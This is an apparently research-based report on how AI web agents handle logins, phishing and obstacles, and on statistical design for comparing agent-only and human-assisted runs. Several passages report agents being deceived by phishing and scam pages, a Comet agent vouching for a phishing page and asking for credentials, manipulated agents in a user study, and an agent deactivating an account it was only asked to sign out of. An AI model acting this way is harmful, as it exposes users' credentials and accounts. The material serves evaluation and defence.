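Current products offer several login arrangements, which differ in who handles the password and in how much the agent can do afterwards.

| Arrangement | Who or what handles the password | What the agent can do after login | What the person still does |
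|---|---|---|---|
| Human takeover with the agent's view suspended | The person, the browser and the website | Use the whole account, within the product's rules | Notice the request, check the address, type the password and any code |
| Session already signed in | Nobody during the run | Use every account that is signed in, within the product's rules | Choose the accounts beforehand and sign in again when a session expires |
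| Password manager | The password manager, the browser and the website | Use the whole account, within the product's rules | Approve each request, or each website once |
| Limited delegated access | Only the service, during setup | Use only the permitted functions | Grant and review permissions |

OpenAI's cloud browser uses a form of human takeover. When ChatGPT reaches a supported login page, it pauses, and a second model checks the request and the page for signs of phishing, an attempt to steal credentials through a false message or website. The user can check the address, see a preview and inspect the live page before entering a username, a password and, if necessary, a security code. The credentials go directly to the remote browser. According to OpenAI, the model cannot see the username or password, and ChatGPT does not store them. The agent then continues in the signed-in account but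 should ask for confirmation before actions such as payments.

AgentBay also has the person type directly into the browser, but Piao and colleagues do not say whether the agent can still see the page while the person types. Their system can stream the screen to the user and the agent at the same time. A website normally displays a password as dots, which protects it in a screenshot, but an agent that reads the page's code may still read the password.

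If the user is already logged in, nobody has to type a password. After a login, the website gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that identifies the user on later visits. An agent in the same browser can then act as that user. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* explains how users can import cookies from their own browser. Every website on the list is selected by default, and the user has to deselect any they want to leave out. Banks, email and sign-in providers are labelled and appear first. Claude can also use logins made in this browser in later sessions. Anthropic strongly advises against using the browser for sensitive matters such as financial accounts.

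Hiding a password offers only partial protection because a session cookie is enough to enter an account without the password or a second factor, as Notebookcheck points out in a discussion of OpenAI's system. Being signed in to several websites adds another risk. Browsers normally restrict one website's access to another's data, but University of Washington researchers found that seven browsers with built-in agents differed in how they handled this restriction. An agent with access to both an email account and a malicious page could carry information between them.

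A password manager can keep the password from the agent without making the person type it. 1Password has a version for Claude, which works as follows:

1. Claude asks for a login for a particular website and can give a reason.
2. 1Password shows the user the request and suggests a matching login. The user can approve it, choose another or refuse.
3. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the login and submits the form.
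4. If the submission fails, 1Password clears the fields before Claude can look at the page again.

Claude learns the username and whether the login succeeded, but not the password or any one-time code. 1Password's approval lasts for one agent session, up to nine hours. The system launched in July 2026, according to Copes's *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords*. According to 1Password's setup guide, it requires a Mac, does not support passkeys, and may not work with logins through another service, such as Google.

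Google offers a similar arrangement with less supervision. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, users can let Google Password Manager sign Gemini in to a website without sharing the password. They can allow automatic logins for particular websites and withdraw this permission later. Automatic logins save effort, but they also remove a chance for the user to notice that a task doesn't need a login.

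Of the four arrangements, only limited delegated access is designed to restrict what the agent can do. The user signs in with the service itself and grants an app certain permissions, for example to read invoices but not change the payment method. OpenAI recommends using a connected app instead of the browser when the app supports the task. In a related approach, websites offer agents specific tools within the user's signed-in session, but OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* warns that these can expose functions the webpage does not have. A test of a connected app may bypass the login page, in which case it would not measure a web agent's ability to use one.

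Users disagree about how much access an agent should have to their passwords. Among the 12 participants in the Magentic-UI study, two liked the idea of the system knowing their passwords, two wanted full control over sensitive information, and one was unsure and wanted a mixture. The study reports no clear preference from the other seven. The unsure participant, whose relatives often forgot their passwords, expected most people to want them filled in automatically. A password manager could do this without revealing passwords to the model, so users would not have to choose between sharing them and typing them every time.

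### What counts as a safe login

A login test should record four outcomes separately:

- Correct login: the browser is signed in to the intended account on the intended website.
- Secret kept from the agent: the password and any security codes are absent from the model's input, its output and the logs.
- No entry on a look-alike site: neither the agent nor the person submits credentials to a false login page.
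- No action beyond the task: the agent changes nothing in the account that the user did not ask it to change.

The researcher can test for leaks by using a different made-up password in each run and searching the prompts, page text and logs for it afterwards. Screenshots need a separate check, because a text search won't find a password inside an image. An agent that receives the password in its instructions always fails this test, even if it logs in successfully.

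To detect unwanted actions, the researcher has to compare the account before and after the run. *WebSP-Eval*, by Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, tested agents on security and privacy settings in real web accounts. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to sign out of Pinterest and deactivated the account instead. Hiding the password would not have prevented this, because the agent was already signed in.

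### Agents on false login pages

Recent experiments differ widely in their results on how readily agents give information to scammers. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on six current models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on rebuilt versions of 363 scam websites. An agent counted as deceived if it took the action the scam required, such as making a payment or submitting credentials.

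| Type of scam website | Share of runs in which agents were deceived |
|---|---|
| All, by model | 11–35% |
| Asks for payment | 28% |
| Asks for credentials, card details or wallet access | 2% |
| Uses credential phishing | 7% |

The last two rows differ because one groups websites by what they ask for and the other by the type of fraud. In both groupings, the agents were much more cautious with credentials than with money. They completed at least 94% of tasks on 53 legitimate websites, so they were not simply refusing everything. When the user's request contained a password, security code or recovery phrase, the agents never submitted it to a scam website.

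Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found far worse results in *LoginTrap*. They tested four older models on 1,175 tasks, using 80 copied webpages that they had altered to make a login seem necessary. On average, the agents followed the false login prompt in 93% of runs and entered private data in 86%.

Several differences could explain the gap between 86% and 2–7%. Guo and colleagues designed their pages to persuade agents and gave the agents made-up private data to use. Wu and colleagues copied scams aimed at people and made sure a warning sign appeared before the final action. They also tested newer models. The low rates in ScamWorld are encouraging for ordinary scams, but they do not show that the same models would resist an attack built for agents.

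Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites may be scams. For the three models they tested this way, the warning reduced deception by 24 percentage points, but it also reduced task completion on legitimate websites by 3 points. A comparison of the two modes should therefore give the agent the same warnings in both, because a better result in hybrid mode could otherwise come from the warning instead of the person.

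### When the agent leads a person to a false page

An agent without the user's password can't give it away, but it can still lead the user to a page that steals it. *Scamlexity*, by the security company Guardio, describes a 2025 demonstration in which Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, received an email that falsely claimed to be from a bank. The agent followed the link to a real phishing page, treated the page as legitimate and asked the user to enter their credentials. Guardio argues that the agent effectively vouched for the page. This single demonstration did not measure how many people would have complied.

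*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies trust in agents more broadly. In it, 303 people did realistic tasks with agents that attackers had manipulated, for example to favour a particular job applicant. An attack was noticed by 8.6% of participants and correctly identified by 2.7%, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could recognise AI risks.

These figures make it unsafe to assume that a person will catch the agent's mistake, especially since reviewers also miss errors in ordinary agent work. They do not measure the share of people who would type a password into a fake login page, because the tasks covered several kinds of deception and a login page has an address that the user can check.

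Human takeover reduces phishing only if the person submits passwords to false login pages less often than the agent would. Suppose the agent opens a false login page in 5 of every 100 tasks. If it has the password and submits it on 7% of these pages, it loses 0.35 passwords per 100 tasks. If a person types the password instead and is fooled half the time, the loss rises to 2.5. An agent that submits the password 86% of the time would lose 4.3, so the person would be safer. The 50% rate for people is an assumption, and it is the most important number to measure in a test of takeover.

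A suitable experiment would show people real and false login pages, some they reached themselves and some an agent opened for them. It should count both the passwords typed into false pages and the real pages that people rejected. The design of the login request also matters. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the task and are easy to verify, but found that security warnings often increased trust in the agent. A visible phishing check could therefore make people less careful with the false pages it misses.

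The password manager 1Password fills in a login only if the page matches a website saved with it, so it should not fill one in at a look-alike address, even if both the agent and the user think the address is real. A determined user can still defeat this protection. If the right login doesn't appear, 1Password's setup guide suggests checking the saved address and updating it if it doesn't match. This advice is useful on a real website, but on a false one it could lead the user to save the scammer's address. Tests should include cases in which the password manager offers no matching login.

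### Restoring accounts between runs

Login tests also need accounts that start every run in the same state. WebSP-Eval has 200 instances of 138 tasks, such as turning off email notifications, on 28 live websites. Ramesh and colleagues created test accounts under a made-up identity, and their software signs in before the agent starts. Each run uses a fresh copy of a Chrome profile. If a website has ended the session, the software replays a recorded login.

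The same software sets the account's starting state. For many on/off settings, the researchers recorded the necessary clicks once and then used them to create both starting states, on and off. If the task is to turn off notifications and they are already off, the agent should leave them alone. Settings with several options start at the least private or least secure one. To test whether an agent can end old sessions, the software first creates five of them.

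These starting states can change the result considerably. Of 62 tasks with both versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 41 (66%) when the settings started on and 30 (48%) when they started off. If a researcher runs agent-only mode first, the agent turns a setting off, and nobody restores it before the hybrid run, hybrid mode could score 18 percentage points lower because it started from the harder state.

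Each run of a password test has to start signed out. If the browser keeps its cookies, a person may have to type the password in the first run but not in the second, which would make the second run look less demanding. Between runs, the researcher should delete the cookies, end any remaining sessions on the website, undo changes to the account and replace any leaked password.

WebSP-Eval does not test logging in, so its results apply only to what agents do afterwards. Ramesh and colleagues excluded websites that required more than one form of authentication, as well as financial websites that needed real personal details. They also used tools to avoid bot detection and solve CAPTCHAs automatically, which would be unsuitable for a test that treats these barriers as a website's refusal. Their method of restoring accounts is still useful for password tests, but some test accounts should require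 a security code, because a person may have to supply it even when software can fill in the password.

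## What a small number of runs can show

An agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, even if both start from the same account, page and instructions. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each of OSWorld's desktop tasks. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% all ten times. On the roughly 42% of tasks that it solved in some runs but not all, a single run could have shown either a success or a failure.

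An agent's score can vary between runs even when the model is set to choose its words without randomness. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested twelve combinations of model, settings and software ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. For each combination, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. The variation persisted at "temperature 0", a setting at which the model should always choose the most likely next word, because small differences in how the hardware does the calculations can still change a word. In one pair of runs, an early change of phrasing led the agent to search one file in the first run and a whole folder in the second, and only the second run succeeded.

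A comparison of two modes therefore needs enough runs to tell the effect of the mode from this background variation.

### Five tasks against six

Apart from the obstacle test, Piao and colleagues ran an agent called SeeAct on 14 easy tasks from Online-Mind2Web, both on a physical machine and in the AgentBay sandbox. It scored 35.71% (5 tasks) on the physical machine and 42.86% (6 tasks) in the sandbox. They describe this as "proving" that the sandbox is more user-friendly for agents, but the claim is based on a difference of one task.

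A confidence interval shows how precisely a test of 14 tasks measures an agent's success rate. The agent's true success rate is the rate it would reach over an endless supply of similar tasks, and any 14 of those tasks will probably give a somewhat higher or lower figure. If the test were repeated many times with new samples of tasks, about 95% of the resulting 95% confidence intervals would contain the true rate.

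With *p* as the observed success rate and *n* as the number of trials, the textbook formula is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This formula assumes that the observed rates follow a bell curve around the true rate, which is a poor approximation in small samples. If an agent succeeds in all 14 tasks, the interval has zero width, as if the agent could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found such intervals in a real benchmark of 20 questions, and others that extended below 0% or above 100%. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

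Better methods are just as easy to use. This table applies four methods to 29 successes in 30 trials:

| Method | How it works | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | Estimates the margin of error from the observed rate | 90–103% |
| Wilson | Includes every true rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 of its own standard errors | 83–99% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | Uses the exact probabilities of each number of successes | 83–99.9% |
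| Bayesian | Starts with all success rates equally likely and updates them with the results | 83–99% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian method, because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also chose Wilson intervals for single success rates after simulating tests with 15 to 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for AgentBay's 14-task test.

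The Wilson intervals for that test are about 16–61% for the physical machine and 21–67% for the sandbox. They overlap almost completely, but overlap is only a rough way to compare two rates. The Bayesian method compares them more directly. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand and the two sets of runs are independent, the test raises the probability that the sandbox has the higher true rate from 50% to about 64%.

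A difference of one task is also to be expected from an agent that works equally well on both machines. If it had a 39% chance of solving each task, two sets of 14 runs would differ by at least one task about 85% of the time. Even a difference that held up over many runs might not mean that the sandbox is easier to use. In the OSWorld experiments, cosmetic changes to the environment reduced the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%.

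### Comparing the same tasks in both modes

Some tasks are harder than others, which adds noise if each mode gets different tasks. In a paired comparison, both modes attempt the same tasks and the researcher compares their results on each one.

Suppose an agent completes 11 of 20 tasks alone and 17 in hybrid mode. These totals could come from quite different results:

| | Nothing lost in hybrid mode | Three tasks lost in hybrid mode |
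|---|---|---|
| Both modes succeed | 11 | 8 |
| Only hybrid mode succeeds | 6 | 9 |
| Only agent-only mode succeeds | 0 | 3 |
| Neither succeeds | 3 | 0 |
| **Exact paired *p*-value** | **0.03** | **0.15** |

The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the mode made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired successes and failures, ignores tasks with the same result in both modes. If the mode made no difference, each remaining task would be equally likely to favour either mode, like a coin toss. In the first column, all six remaining tasks favour hybrid mode, and six coin tosses all land on the same side only 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). The nine-to-three split in the second column is much less unusual.

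A test that used only the totals, 11 and 17, would give a *p*-value of 0.08 in both cases. Researchers should therefore publish all four counts, which also show whether hybrid mode caused any failures.

The exact version of McNemar's test cannot give a significant result unless at least six tasks have different outcomes under the two conditions. In AgentBay's 14-task test, the agent solved one more task in the sandbox than on the other machine. A difference of one task gives an exact *p*-value of 1, the highest possible, whichever tasks the agent solved on each machine.

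Specialists disagree on the best interval for the size of a paired difference. Bowyer and colleagues favour a Bayesian method, but in Arawjo's simulations an older formula by Bonett and Price was more reliable in the worst cases and much faster. Both papers advise against the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the observed results, because its intervals are usually too narrow in small samples.

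### Reconstructing the obstacle test

AgentBay's obstacle test found much larger differences, but Piao and colleagues do not give the number of trials. The rounded percentages narrow down what that number could be. The reconstruction below is an inference that assumes both modes had the same number of trials for each obstacle and that every trial was scored as either a success or a failure.

For floating ads, the reported success rates of 97% for the hybrid mode and 27% for the agent-only mode require at least 30 trials per mode. With fewer than 29 trials, no number of successes rounds to 97%, and with exactly 29, none rounds to 27%. With 30 trials, 29 successes round to 97% and 8 round to 27%. By the same reasoning, the CAPTCHA rates of 64% and 95% require at least 22 trials per mode.

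| Obstacle | Agent-only mode | Hybrid mode | Gap (95% interval) | Exact *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating ad | 8 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 70 points (48–83) | Below 0.000001 |
| CAPTCHA | 14 of 22 | 21 of 22 | 32 points (8–53) | 0.02 |

The intervals combine the Wilson intervals for the two modes. The *p*-values come from Fisher's exact test, which treats the modes as separate groups, because the paired results are unknown. Even with the fewest trials consistent with the reported results, both differences are larger than chance would normally produce, although the CAPTCHA difference could be anywhere from modest to very large.

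The paper's relative gains of 259% and 48% don't match these counts. Going from 8 successes to 29 is a gain of 263%, and going from 14 to 21 is a gain of 50%. Either the team calculated the gains from the rounded percentages, or it ran more trials. If the gains come from the original counts, the smallest numbers of trials that fit the published figures rise to 63 per mode for ads and 39 per mode for CAPTCHAs, which would make chance an even less likely explanation for the differences. A hundred trials per mode would fit all the published figures.

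The evidence on CAPTCHAs would be weaker if the modes had different numbers of trials. For example, 9 successes in 14 agent-only runs and 18 in 19 hybrid runs also fit the percentages, and would give a *p*-value of 0.06. The difference for ads would still be far larger than chance is likely to produce.

A loose definition of success, helpers who already knew the test, and figures that may be hypothetical are therefore stronger reasons than chance to doubt the obstacle results. A confidence interval covers only chance variation in which trials succeeded, so it can't account for these problems. Errors of this kind can be large. Caban cites a study in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. More trials with the same simulated user would have narrowed the confidence interval without correcting the error.

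More trials do not remove a model judge's bias either. Arawjo found that this bias can create false differences even when the judge agrees closely with people. The proposed correction estimates the bias from a random sample of runs that people have also judged.

### Many trials on a few websites

These calculations also assume that the trials are independent. Suppose a researcher runs 100 trials of an ad test on five websites, 20 on each. If the agent can never find the close button on one site, all 20 trials there will fail for the same reason. If the researcher counts them as 20 separate pieces of evidence, they will be far too confident about how the agent would do on other sites.

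The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly results cluster. It is the share of the total variation that lies between websites. With *m* trials on each site:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

effective number of trials = total trials / design effect

Suppose an agent runs 20 trials on each of five websites, and ρ, the correlation between outcomes on the same site, is 0.3. The design effect is then 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 100 trials give about as much information as 15 independent ones. For a success rate of 64%, the 95% Wilson interval widens from 54–73% to about 39–83%. More trials on the same five sites would add little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 5/0.3, or about 17. One trial on each of 100 websites would count as 100 independent trials.

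The design effect comes from survey research, where people from the same household or district tend to give similar answers, but it can be just as large in tests of AI. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four language models answered 120 prompts five times each. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, which made the 2,400 answers equivalent to about 407 independent ones. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues ran agents up to 64 times on each question in GAIA and found correlations between 0.304 and 0.774. At a correlation of 0.7, the 100 trials on five websites would be equivalent to only 7 independent ones. These correlations are for repeated runs of the same question, though, and results from different tasks on one website may be less correlated.

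Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated an agent that attempted 20 tasks 20 times each, with an average success rate of 48%. Treating all 400 runs as independent gives a standard error (the typical error in the average) of 2.5 percentage points. Accounting for the runs being grouped into 20 tasks raises it to 7.3 points. The larger figure applies to conclusions about similar tasks in general. A researcher who only wants to know how the agent does on those 20 tasks can make the estimate as precise as they like by adding more repetitions.

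On a fixed budget, adding tasks usually supports general conclusions better than repeating the same ones. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of 10 tasks, if the variation between tasks is five times the variation between runs. However, the paper's basic formula for a confidence interval treats every run as independent, so it does not reflect this advantage of adding tasks.

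Clustering weakens a comparison less if both modes are tested on the same websites. A difficult site lowers both success rates, so its difficulty partly cancels out of the gap between them. The design effect for the gap therefore depends on how much the benefit of hybrid mode varies between sites. For this reason, *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, calculates the correlation from paired differences. The benefit could vary a great deal in an ad test, where a person might be essential on a site with a tiny close button but make no difference on one with a large, labelled button.

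### How many trials a comparison needs

A test's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a significance threshold of 0.05. If the two modes have true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the trials are independent, the number needed in each mode is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

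| True success rates | Gap | Trials per mode |
|---|---|---|
| 64% and 95% | 31 points | about 23 |
| 80% and 90% | 10 points | about 200 |
| 90% and 95% | 5 points | about 430 |

Fisher's exact test is more conservative and would require nearly 30 trials per mode for the first comparison. The bottom row will matter more as agents improve. A team that can detect AgentBay's CAPTCHA gap with a few dozen trials would need several hundred to show that a person raises a good agent's success rate from 90% to 95%.

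Pairing reduces these numbers if the two modes tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, comparing 90% with 95% takes about 230 tasks per mode instead of 430. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found a similar effect across 40 comparisons between language models, where pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15.

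Kotawala also warns of a common mistake. Many calculators give the sample size for two separate groups, and users may multiply it by one minus the correlation to adjust for pairing. With three of the five calculators and formulas in the paper, this gives about half the correct number. For success rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

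Detecting small improvements takes many runs, even on large benchmarks. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a gain of 2 percentage points typically takes about 9 runs of all 500 programming tasks for each agent, and that a gain of 1 point takes 36. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) puts less emphasis on repetition. It tested two models three times on a set of tool-use tasks and found standard deviations of only 1.21 and 0.70 points, too small to change their ranking. Bjarnason and colleagues found similar standard deviations, from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and variation of this size matters when agents are 2 points apart but hardly at all when they are 70 points apart.

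### When nothing goes wrong

Detecting rare harms takes even more trials, because a test can easily miss them. For example, none of the attacks in Magentic-UI's 24 adversarial scenarios succeeded with the default safeguards.

To find an upper limit on the true failure rate, one can ask how high it could be before 24 clean results became implausible. If the system fails with probability *p* in each scenario, it passes all 24 with probability (1 − *p*)²⁴. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

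upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 11.7%

If 24 trials produce no failures, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is 11.7%. If the true rate were higher than that, 24 trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. The "rule of three" gives a quick estimate of the limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials, which is 12.5% here.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
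|---|---|
| 24 | 12% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on testing AI evaluation systems, applies this method to its own result of no false detections in 20 components. It calculates a limit of 13.9% and compares that with a tolerance of 20% that it had set beforehand. This is more informative than reporting "no failures", and it requires the researcher to decide how much risk is acceptable.

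The limit for Magentic-UI is calculated as if the 24 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks. The developers wrote them by hand, so the figure is only a rough guide. For the twelve prompt injections alone, the limit is 22%.

Another way to interpret a clean result is to compare two possible failure rates. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) divides the probability of the result under one rate by its probability under the other. Twenty-four clean scenarios are about 170 times more likely with a failure rate of 1% than with one of 20%, so they are strong evidence against the higher rate. They barely help distinguish 1% from 0.5%. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should give the 1% rate a probability of 47% afterwards.

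Improving the attacks can be more useful than adding scenarios. In one of Kaur's examples, a persistent attacker succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% against a safe one. A single failed attempt therefore multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. If an attack works equally well on both systems, its failure provides no evidence, however often the researcher repeats it.

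### Results chosen after the fact

A *p*-value is easy to misread when a researcher tests several obstacles and emphasises the most impressive result. Suppose human help makes no difference on any obstacle, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 14% with three independent tests (1 − 0.95³) and 40% with ten.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. AgentBay compared the two modes on two obstacles, ads and CAPTCHAs, so the threshold would be 0.025. In the smallest reconstruction, the *p*-value for CAPTCHAs is 0.021, which just passes. If the team had also compared the modes on a third obstacle and left it out of the paper, the threshold would be 0.017 and the CAPTCHA result would fail. The ad result would pass in either case.

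Choosing the obstacles on which the agent did worst can also exaggerate the benefit of hybrid mode. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50% on each of ten obstacles, and a researcher tries each one ten times. By chance alone, the lowest measured success rate will average about 26%. If the researcher then tests only that obstacle in hybrid mode and the person adds nothing, success will still appear to rise by about 24 points. Piao and colleagues call their three obstacles typical automation failures but do not explain how they chose them. This effect could have inflated AgentBay's gaps, although it would have to be extreme to account for 70 points.

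Selecting runs has the same effect as selecting obstacles. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results. In the programming tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the same agent scored from 28.8% to 32.4% over ten runs. Publishing its worst run as the baseline and its best as a new version would show an improvement of 3.6 points, even though the agent had not changed.

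A researcher who used early results to choose an obstacle can still get a fair estimate by discarding those results and running new trials in both modes.

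## Designing a comparison and judging where it applies

A fair comparison of agent-only and hybrid mode needs at least two more arms, one in which ordinary software helps the agent and one in which people work without the agent. The design below uses 120 tasks and 60 people to measure how much a person on call adds when an ad covers the page or a CAPTCHA appears. A researcher could change any of its numbers. The design leaves password entry for a separate test because it depends on account access rather than skill.

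### Four arms, 120 tasks and 60 people

The tasks run on copies of 40 real websites, three tasks per site. Each task has three versions with the same instruction and correct end state: one without an obstacle, one with a covering ad and one with a CAPTCHA. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* pairs its 519 tasks this way, and its rules for obstacles are worth copying. An obstacle must appear identically in every run, leave signs an agent can detect, allow a competent user to get past it, and resemble something that goes wrong on real websites.

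Each of the 360 task versions runs once in each arm, which makes 1,440 runs:

| Arm | What is available |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | The agent can ask for help, but an automatic reply tells it that nobody is available and that it should continue if it can |
| Agent with software | The same, plus an ad blocker and one restart if the agent reports failure |
| Hybrid | A person answers the agent's requests |
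| Person alone | A person does the task in the agent's browser |

The test sites state that agents may attempt the CAPTCHA, so the same rule applies in every arm. The agent should be one that people would choose to use, because a person can easily improve on an obviously weak agent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* used the strongest agent from its first phase for this reason.

An agent with no memory between runs can attempt every version of a task, but people remember. The researcher therefore divides the tasks into ten sets of 12 and randomly assigns six people to each set. Three task versions and two human arms make six combinations, which rotate among the six people. The first three people in a set would do the following:

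| | Tasks 1–2 | Tasks 3–4 | Tasks 5–6 | Tasks 7–8 | Tasks 9–10 | Tasks 11–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Hybrid, clear | Hybrid, ad | Hybrid, CAPTCHA | Alone, clear | Alone, ad | Alone, CAPTCHA |
| Person 2 | Hybrid, ad | Hybrid, CAPTCHA | Alone, clear | Alone, ad | Alone, CAPTCHA | Hybrid, clear |
| Person 3 | Hybrid, CAPTCHA | Alone, clear | Alone, ad | Alone, CAPTCHA | Hybrid, clear | Hybrid, ad |

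After six people, every task version has one hybrid run and one run by a person alone, and nobody has seen the same task twice. Three of the six start with their hybrid tasks and three with the tasks they do alone. *ALLOY* (2025), a study of reusable agent workflows, also varied the order of tasks between participants to control for learning and fatigue. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) balanced the order in which 12 people used two assistants, then ran an autonomous agent six times on the same eight tasks. Running the agent separately is acceptable in principle because it doesn't improve with practice, but a change to the model or the website between the two stages could affect the result. Running all the arms over the same days in random order is safer.

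*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* shows the problem with testing agents in a fixed order. Four participants who had rated the original agent returned to try the version that predicts interventions, and their ratings rose by 36.8% on average. The paper attributes this entirely to the predictions, because the underlying agent had not changed. But the participants now had practice, and people who enjoyed the first session were probably more likely to return.

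### Limits, help and records

Every run starts from a fresh copy of the website and a new browser session, and ends after ten minutes, including any time spent waiting for a person. A shared step limit would be harder to apply. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* allowed agents at most 40 actions and recorded a median of 47 raw browser events for people on their first attempt at an obstructed task, but the two counts are not comparable because those events are smaller units than an agent's actions.

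The rule for help has to be in writing before the first run. One possible version is:

1. The agent asks for help after two failed attempts at the same step, or when it lacks information or permission. It can ask at most three times.
2. The person works on arithmetic problems until a request arrives and does not watch the agent.
3. The person does only what the agent asked for, then hands back control. They do not volunteer information or finish the task.
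4. If the person does not respond within two minutes, the agent receives the same automatic reply as in agent-only mode.

This rule is stricter than everyday use, where a person might point out a wrong date without being asked. The result therefore applies only to help that the agent requests, and testing unrequested takeover would require a separate arm. *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of privacy protection for web agents, had a looser rule: participants had 15 minutes per task, did not have to watch the agent, and could try as often as they liked. These conditions are realistic, but a comparison that used them would have to allow the agent the same retries when it works alone.

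A program checks the stored data at the end of each run. If the result needs judgment, the judge sees the task and the end state but not which arm produced it. The log records the time of every action and whether the agent, the person or other software took it. It also contains the agent's requests, the person's replies and what was on the person's screen. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, recommend treating approvals, rejections and takeovers as events in the run, because they can change what the agent is allowed to do next.

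Each of these choices removes a different rival explanation for a higher score in hybrid mode:

| Choice | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Same model, browser, network and instructions for the agent | Hybrid mode used a better product |
| A version of each task without an obstacle | The agent would have failed the task anyway |
| Automatic replies in agent-only mode | Stopping to ask improved the run, whatever the answer |
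| Ad blocker and restart | Software or a second attempt would have worked as well |
| People working alone | The person could have done as well without the agent |
| No repeated tasks | The person remembered the solution |
| Both orders, assigned at random | Practice or tiredness favoured one mode |
| Fresh starting state | An earlier run had made the task easier or harder |
| Same time limit | Hybrid runs had longer to succeed |
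| Written help rule and a log of actions | The person took over the whole task |
| Blind judging | The judge expected hybrid mode to do better |

With 120 tasks per obstacle, the design has a good chance of detecting a rise in success from 80% to 93% if results don't cluster strongly by website. It would probably miss a rise from 90% to 95%.

### Live websites and replicas

Live websites would undermine several of these controls. *WebHarbor* (2026), which builds copies of real sites for testing agents, found that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in the Online-Mind2Web benchmark. It also found that 22% of the tasks in another benchmark, WebVoyager, were outdated because the websites had changed. In a separate study that Yuan and colleagues cite, 12% of sampled web tasks expired within a year.

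How often websites block agents depends heavily on the setup. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on building web agents from reusable skills, removed only 20 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks because websites blocked its network. The difference from 38% comes partly from the definition, since the researchers removed only whole websites and ignored CAPTCHAs at login. Their browser also identified itself as ordinary desktop Chrome.

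Removing tasks can change a score considerably. *Back to Basics* left out 107 WebVoyager tasks that were outdated or impossible from the network it used, which raised one agent's success rate from 60.3% to 69.2%. This is reasonable for comparing agents, but it could bias a comparison with hybrid mode. If a person could have got past some of the blocked pages, the comparison loses some of the cases in which hybrid mode helps. Researchers should remove a task only if nobody can complete it in either mode, and report how many they removed.

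*Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), a revised procedure for the WebVoyager benchmark, notes that evaluations have no standard way of handling CAPTCHAs and rate limits, so published success rates may not be comparable. It recommends minimising the effect of these barriers, but a study of human takeover has to measure that effect.

A live test can be made more stable, though not fully repeatable. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark on 108 live websites, uses relative dates, ranges in place of exact values, and several acceptable answers, but its developers still expect scores to drift. *AgentHeal* instead recorded 180 real access barriers on 121 websites and replays the same responses to every agent. It also gives credit for asking a person when only the user can unlock the page. Recordings suit a page that refuses access, but a long booking process needs a working copy of the site because the agent may do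 something the recording doesn't cover.

On replica websites, the researcher decides how often each obstacle appears. Tests on them can therefore measure how much a person helps once an ad covers the page, but finding out how often that happens requires observing real browsing.

### From obstacle gains to an overall gain

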